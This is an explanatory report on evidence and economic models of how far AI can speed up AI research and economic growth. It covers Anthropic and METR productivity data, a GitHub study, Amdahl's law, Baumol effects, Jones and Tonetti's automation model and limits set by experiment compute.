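Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

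All of these figures come from the company, and the last reflects only what its staff believed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

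These answers can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needed in an hour instead of a week. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives the work as an example of something that would not otherwise have been done. Counting it as four years saved would greatly exaggerate how much faster research had become.

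The survey also relied on a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which 16 experienced developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. AI tools made those developers 19% less productive. The tools have improved since early 2025, but newer experiments have run into selection problems, which METR hopes to reduce with shorter experiments and higher pay (METR 2026).

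METR (2026) also used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate their time savings, which ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on those tasks. The author thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower, since people don't produce ten times as much value just because some of their tasks take a tenth of the time.

The best evidence on what happens after the coding stage comes from measuring developers' output rather than asking them how productive they are. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what each produced over the following months.

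They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that complete a coding task on their own. The table shows how much each tool added 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a version published for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Autonomous agents |
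|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Together, the three tools raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so increased activity around the time developers adopt a new tool can't explain most of the gain in commits.

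Under Amdahl's law, if coding had been about 23% of the work, making it instantaneous would have raised releases by 30%, with nothing else changed. Demirer and colleagues fit a more flexible model, in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily AI output can replace human effort. An elasticity below 1 means the scarcer input limits the result. They estimate 0.25, so a developer with plenty of AI-written code still needs nearly as much human effort to review and publish it.

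They also counted new applications in four online stores. The number of new apps rose in most stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

This is strong evidence that faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the sample leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and a release isn't a scientific result. A delay may also explain part of the gap, since releases rose gradually after developers adopted the tools.

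Anthropic's assessments of its own research show a similar gap. In July 2026, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, but the company judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the argument to research in general. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose work on diminishing returns came up earlier.) In his model, a project consists of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The parameter θ describes how well strong performance on one task makes up for weak performance on another. At θ = −1, overall progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is the kind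 of average in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one improves without limit, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Jones also lets the laboratory reallocate its budget. About a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If the machines, buildings and materials became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/(2/3) = 1.5. The laboratory would also no longer need to spend money on them, so it could put 1.5 times as much labour into the remaining tasks. Progress would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

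The second factor of 1.5 depends on finding more good researchers at current wages. One laboratory may manage this, but a whole industry would struggle to do it quickly. The total speed-up is also smaller if AI improves only some of the machines. If half of the non-human spending goes on equipment that AI doesn't improve, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the total speed-up is 1.44.

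The ceiling rises quickly once AI takes over tasks from people. With infinitely capable AI and θ = −1, automating a quarter of the human tasks speeds up progress by at most 4 times, automating half by at most 9 times, and automating 90% by at most 225 times. These ceilings are higher than Amdahl's because the laboratory moves the freed people and money to the remaining tasks. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

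He supports the choice of θ with a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which estimated a value of about −1 for the median field. That study compared teams of people, so applying its estimate to machines is an assumption. He also points out that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The example shows how little speeding up one task can change a field, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could take over many tasks at once.

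### When the automated share rises

The limit that Amdahl's law places on acceleration depends on p, which AI developers are trying to raise. The table gives the speed-up for several values of p when automated work becomes 10 times as fast, 100 times as fast or instantaneous.

| p | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
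| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If automated work takes no time, halving the share of work left to humans doubles the speed of research. Automating the first half of the work therefore speeds up research by the same factor as going from 98% to 99% automation. A laboratory could automate tasks for years with modest gains in speed, and then accelerate enormously as it automated the last few.

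Suppose p rises from zero by 10 percentage points a year and automated work is instantaneous. After t years, research goes 10/(10 − t) times as fast. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year ten, with the same B of 1 as the 1960 population curve. In the first five years, the laboratory does work that would have taken about 7 years at the old pace. It does another 16 years' worth in the next four years, and then 23 years' worth in less than eleven months.

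So a model based on a bottleneck can produce the same explosive curve as a model based on feedback. The outcome depends on how p, the automated share of the work, approaches 1. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work each year, research speed doubles every year and growth is exponential. If AI can never do the last tenth of the work, research levels off at ten times its old speed. If automated work still takes some time, the overall speed-up can never exceed s, the speed-up on the automated work, even at full automation.

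Even in the tenfold case, people do essential work, so an AI that cannot replace researchers could still make a laboratory several times as fast. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

Some evidence suggests that p has been rising. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If these were true speed-ups, p would have to be at least 0.23, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. Because the estimates are self-reported, the rise is more informative than the levels. In the GitHub study, autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by more than twice as much as the number of commits, which suggests that newer tools also help with later stages of the work.

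### What could keep people in the loop

Judgement is the obvious candidate for work that AI cannot take over. Researchers have to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list a lack of such "taste" as one reason AI's contribution to research could weaken as the supply of AI grows faster than that of people. They roughly estimate that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration.

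Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' answers were preferred only about 20% of the time.

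In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

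Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from routine work, such as making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never develops good taste, Anthropic argues, people could spend their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that involves setting directions, and each of them would steer far more research. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup depends heavily on the size of that fraction. If setting directions is 9% of the work, research can go at most about 11 times as fast as before, but if it is 1%, the limit is 100 times.

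Verification may be harder to reduce, because it grows with the amount of work that needs checking. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, which *When AI builds itself* calls a sign of Amdahl's law. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents increased warnings from automatic code checkers by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. These increases persisted even where the speed gains faded.

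In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the gap will widen. In their theoretical model, computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and experience. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, since both systems may miss the same errors.

Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is useful, but most would still have gone undetected. Verification is probably easiest to automate where a computer can test the result directly, as with code that must run faster while giving the same answers.

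Some research steps depend on physical processes that greater intelligence doesn't speed up. For example, observing the effects of taking a drug for twenty years takes at least twenty years. Jones therefore expects much larger gains from AI in pure mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle physics.

Laboratories can still reorganise their work around a slow step. If a project needs six experiments that each take a month, and AI analysis makes three of them unnecessary, the waiting time halves although no experiment runs any faster. Laboratories can also run experiments at the same time if none depends on another's results. Changes like these reduce the slow share of the work, which is fixed in Amdahl's law.

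But new tools can create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people continued to do a large share of the important research. If AI has a similar effect, p could stay well below 1 even as AI takes over most of what researchers do today.

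## The Baumol effect in models of an AI economy

Work that machines cannot speed up limits an economy much as it limits a laboratory, and it also takes up a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. His main example was the performing arts. Four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did in Beethoven's day, but their pay has had to keep up with pay in factories, where output per worker has risen many times over. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

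Economists who build this effect into models of AI can get slow growth even from extremely capable machines.

### A two-sector example

Imagine 100 workers on equal pay. Fifty make gadgets and fifty care for patients, and each produces one unit a year. The gadget makers then become more productive while the carers do not, so gadgets get cheaper. Suppose that whenever gadgets become 1% cheaper relative to care, people buy 0.5% more of them relative to care. The economy then changes like this:

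| Gadgets per worker | Price of a gadget, relative to care | Workers making gadgets | Gadgets made | Care provided | Gadgets' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9 | 909 | 91 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 9,901 | 99 | 1% |

People end up with nearly 200 times as many gadgets, but spend only 1% of their income on them because the price has fallen so far. Most gadget makers have become carers. The amount of care has almost doubled and cannot rise much further, since there are only 100 workers. Another hundredfold improvement in making gadgets would free less than one more worker.

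### The constant-elasticity function

Economists usually describe such an economy with a constant-elasticity production function. For two tasks it is

Y = [α·X₁^ρ + (1 − α)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the first task. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which means that when the first task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the second. In the gadget example, σ was 0.5.

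If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As X₁ grows without limit, X₁^ρ then shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)·X₂

This is finite. With α and σ both at 0.5, total output cannot exceed twice X₂. In the gadget example, X₂ itself can double as workers move into care, so total output can rise at most fourfold. If σ is 1 or more, infinite output of one task makes total output infinite.

Nobody observes α directly, but statisticians do measure what share of spending goes to each task. If a task takes a share s of spending and its output becomes infinite while the other tasks stay as they are, total output rises by a factor of

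(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

### Infinite software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) asks what would happen if people had infinite software today. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so GDP would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, making people about 2% richer.

The same formula covers a much larger change, in which machines do all cognitive work infinitely well. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and if half of that pays for cognitive work, s is one-third. The gain depends heavily on σ:

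| σ | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

In the published essay, the gain is only 19% even when AI replaces half of all inputs, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that printed the essay. The formula gives that result when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.2.

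The formula underestimates these gains if displaced workers find other work, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Suppose everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The number of workers in those jobs would double, and with σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, which is a large gain but still far from explosive growth.

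The projected gain in output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett estimated that a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce would raise output 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett drew on the Covid pandemic, when firms quickly moved in-person work online. But a meeting that moves online is still the same task, so this shift is weak evidence about whether more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

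Computers provide better evidence that σ is low. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously throughout. If σ were above 1, buyers would have responded to cheaper computing by spending a larger share on it. However, those computers could do only a limited range of tasks. When machines take over new tasks, the spending on those tasks shifts to machines, so AI could push computers' share back up.

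### Partial and full automation

The set of tasks that machines do has grown for a long time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled this growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. As β rises, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. This makes labour more productive in proportion to

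(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

If machines take over a constant share x of the remaining tasks each year, labour's productivity grows at x/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2% a year. Growth can stay at that rate indefinitely, because there are always some tasks left to automate. Partial automation is therefore compatible with the steady 2% growth recorded in the United States.

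By contrast, fully automating both goods production and research restores the feedback in Roodman's model. Output can again buy more workers and better technology, so growth can become infinite at a finite date.

### How much growth came from automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, have tried to measure this process. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from the point that a firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the workers would have. They write

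productivity growth = b + s·m

where s is capital's share of income, m is how much faster machines improve than people, and b is growth from everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour and capital.

They estimate b and m for American private business from 1950 to 2023 in four steps:

- Official statistics give productivity growth of 1.2% a year and an average capital share of 35%. From output per worker and labour's share of income, Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour's effective productivity grew by 2.3% a year.
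- They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, or about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.
- With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would have raised their productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves about −0.1% for b.
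- Machines must therefore explain all of the 1.2% growth and slightly more. Dividing by the capital share puts m at about 3.6 percentage points a year.

The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people kept. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by pointing out that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. If the assumption holds, 3.6 is a minimum.

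They then imagine that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but that machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Through the Baumol effect, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing. With capital's share s close to zero, faster improvement in machines would hardly have mattered, and 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared.

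The 87% depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have declined. The automation rate matters even more. If firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, m drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and improving machines explain only a few percent of growth. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results and attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to continued automation. In the March draft, which gives the 87%, they still warn that the numbers may change.

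### The two simulations

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to forecast growth. A fixed share of output funds research, which produces ideas, and each idea is harder to find than the last. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

One run of the model uses the rate at which machines have improved in private business since 1950. The other applies the computer industry's rate from 1987 to 2017 to the whole economy.

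| | History continues | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | only with full automation, and not this century | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

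If historical trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Income follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep some tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. According to Balsinde (2026), a summary in *Past Automation and Future AI* of a February talk by the two economists, income would become infinite in about two centuries under full automation.

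The projections have changed between versions. The January draft put the gain by 2060 at 19%. Compared with the March draft, Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth if history continues and considerably faster growth in the computer case, where it reaches 13% by 2040.

The growth equation used for the earlier cases helps explain the two results. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that equals 1 + B. It is 0.95 if history continues and 2.06 in the computer case, so B is about −0.05 and 1.06 respectively. Growth would normally fade with a negative B, but the model's population also grows by 1% a year, which is enough to bring growth very slowly towards 19% a year.

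Because −0.05 is so close to zero, a small change in the automation rate can determine whether growth eventually explodes. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, B turns positive if firms automate about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%. B was positive in the January draft. This sensitivity hardly affects the forecast for 2060, but it makes the model of little use for predicting the distant future.

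In the computer case, the time-left formula 1/(B·g) gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still do many of the tasks at the start. It begins in 2020 with growth at twice the historical rate, so the 40-year duration is more informative than the 2060 end date.

Most of those 40 years pass before growth becomes explosive. Once growth reaches 30%, the same formula gives about three years to the singularity, or perhaps five or six if the formula underestimates the time by the same proportion as before. If takeoff starts at 30% growth, the model therefore has a long approach followed by a fairly fast takeoff. Jones says in his slides that growth could "explode — but slowly", which describes the approach better than the takeoff.

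Both forecasts use the same causal model, but its rates are taken from past trends. The equations alone don't determine whether growth will be slow. The simulations differ mainly in how strongly new ideas improve machines, which Jones and Tonetti set by choosing which industry's history to extend. They regard the two cases as extremes and expect AI to produce a mixture of both.

### Whether AI will resemble past automation

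Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a measure of past growth but doubts that it captures AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. In a real economy, a task that holds back everything else becomes very profitable to automate, so companies should direct research at it. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a related problem with their 1950 experiment, since researchers would probably have worked on other things if firms could not automate new tasks. Their forecast doesn't include directed research.

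Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Davidson and colleagues' explosive model, which a later section covers, includes this feedback. AI might also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, whereas Jones and Tonetti keep the returns to research fixed.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow as fast as companies invest in them. This changes less than it seems to, because an AI that does a person's task already counts as a machine in the model. The outcome depends on how soon such machines can do the tasks that people still do. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

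The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, thinks even the fast scenario is too cautious and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's recent figures. In the model, if the capital share is stable, growth in income per person is roughly 0.5% plus x/0.7, where x is the share of remaining tasks automated each year. Growth of 30% would therefore require automating about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate.

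Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The blogger also expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and thinks their model would produce much the same forecast as the blogger's if it assumed this.

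The evidence for that date is weak. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure programming and machine-learning tasks, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. The blogger makes a stronger point about Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. This is true only if nothing else is scarce. If energy, land or minerals grow slowly and nothing can replace them, they limit output just as human work does. Bayesian Investor does expect energy to restrict growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds that organisations and political systems may be slow to adapt.

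### The last tasks

The disagreement is largely about how quickly machines take over the last human tasks. Suppose people begin by doing every task, all tasks are equally important, and machines then do some of them infinitely well. With σ at 0.3, total output is multiplied as follows:

| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers stop working | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
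| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

If workers can move, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by another 27. As in the partly automated laboratory, the last few tasks make the most difference. With the same elasticity, growth would average about 7% a year if this step took 50 years, but output would nearly double every year if it took five.

Jones accepts that removing the last weak links could cause a growth explosion, but he expects it to take a long time. In the abstract of his essay, he writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links". His slides include the example of self-driving cars, which did well in a desert race in 2005, but people still do most of the driving more than 20 years later. He also cites the steady 2% growth of the American economy, which no earlier technology raised.

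These examples are good evidence that the last part of a task can take far longer to automate than the first. They are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many tasks at once, because each earlier technology replaced people in a limited range of work and left them to do the rest. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

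He expects the dangers to arrive faster than the growth. An economy can grow much faster only after nearly all its weak links improve, but damage to a single link can do great harm. In his model, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, yet somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

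## Experiment compute as a limit on automated AI research

The supply of chips may limit the speed of AI research more than the number of researchers does. Researchers usually can't tell from theory alone which changes will improve a model, so they train models with and without a change and compare the results. The computing power for these tests is called experiment compute. If AI could do the researchers' jobs, a developer might soon have thousands of times as many researchers, but they would have to test their ideas with about the same supply of chips. By some estimates, research would then go only a few times faster, however many researchers there were.

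### What developers spend on experiments

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, comes at the end of a long search. Before it starts, developers try out ideas on models of various sizes, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare the cost of this search with the cost of the final runs at three companies:

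| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from earlier work by Epoch AI, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed training and research as separate costs, but nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes them, so Epoch AI added them together. It then estimated the cost of the final runs from the chips they probably used. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for three to five and a half months.

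MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. One might expect companies behind the frontier to experiment less, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't.

Some of the rest of the R&D spending paid for generating data, not for experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the cost. Even so, developers clearly think experiments are worth billions of dollars, but the spending doesn't show how much progress they would lose with fewer experiments.

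### Millions of researchers on the same chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million automated researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

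Computing power grows much more slowly than that. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This growth may slow once the leading developers use a large share of the world's chips, because they could then expand only as fast as total chip production.

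A chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so developers must divide their chips between the two. Economists have only begun to model this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves experiments for future work.

### The ceiling on research speed

The constant-elasticity function from the previous section shows how much a fixed supply of chips could limit research. Let L be research labour, K experiment compute and Y the speed of research, all set to 1 today. If labour and compute have equal weight,

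Y = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The chips are fixed, so K stays at 1. With a negative ρ and unlimited labour, the formula reduces to

maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.4, an elasticity of about 0.7, the maximum is 2^2.5, or 5.7 times today's speed. With ρ at −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times. The table shows how fast research would go with different amounts of labour:

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
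|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines their argument and reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's. Research might not stay at that maximum. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows again once extra labour stops helping.

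Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times the labour, and by Chan and colleagues' estimate, a company could pass that point as soon as AI matched its human experts.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the inputs have equal weights. Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, and Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what the leading developers spend on research. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the maximum speed falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

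### Estimates from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity is 0.7, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use five times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its budget will fall. If the elasticity is 2, it will use 100 times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share will rise. In general,

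ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. On a graph of ln(K/H) against ln(w/r), σ is the slope of the line. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, pay from company accounts and job adverts, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

This gave an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, so research speed has no ceiling.

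But an experiment on a model the size of those from 2019 may be of little use for building a much larger one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models, because experiments have to grow with those models. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more near-frontier experiments.

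The two versions continued to disagree when Whitfill and Wu changed the data:

| Data | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They disagree because, relative to pay, compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, since the main models grew so quickly. Companies spent a larger share of their money on compute when its price fell relative to pay, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But that growing share also went on experiments whose relative price was rising, which is what we would expect if companies couldn't do without them.

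There is some reason to prefer the near-frontier version. Accounting for the size of the main models completely changed the estimate, which, as Whitfill and Wu point out, should not have happened if only total compute mattered.

However, the data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although they wanted to measure its effect. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the near-frontier version would fit the data closely even if it were wrong.

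Both estimates are also less certain than they look. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the table is below 1, which, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's speed. When they allow for errors in the data, the near-frontier estimate has a standard error of 0.42, so it is just about compatible with the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

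### Ideas that only pay off at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that many algorithmic improvements bring small gains in small models and large gains in large ones. Small experiments may therefore not reliably show what works in large models, so researchers may need more than a few near-frontier experiments.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at this scale was only about 76-fold.

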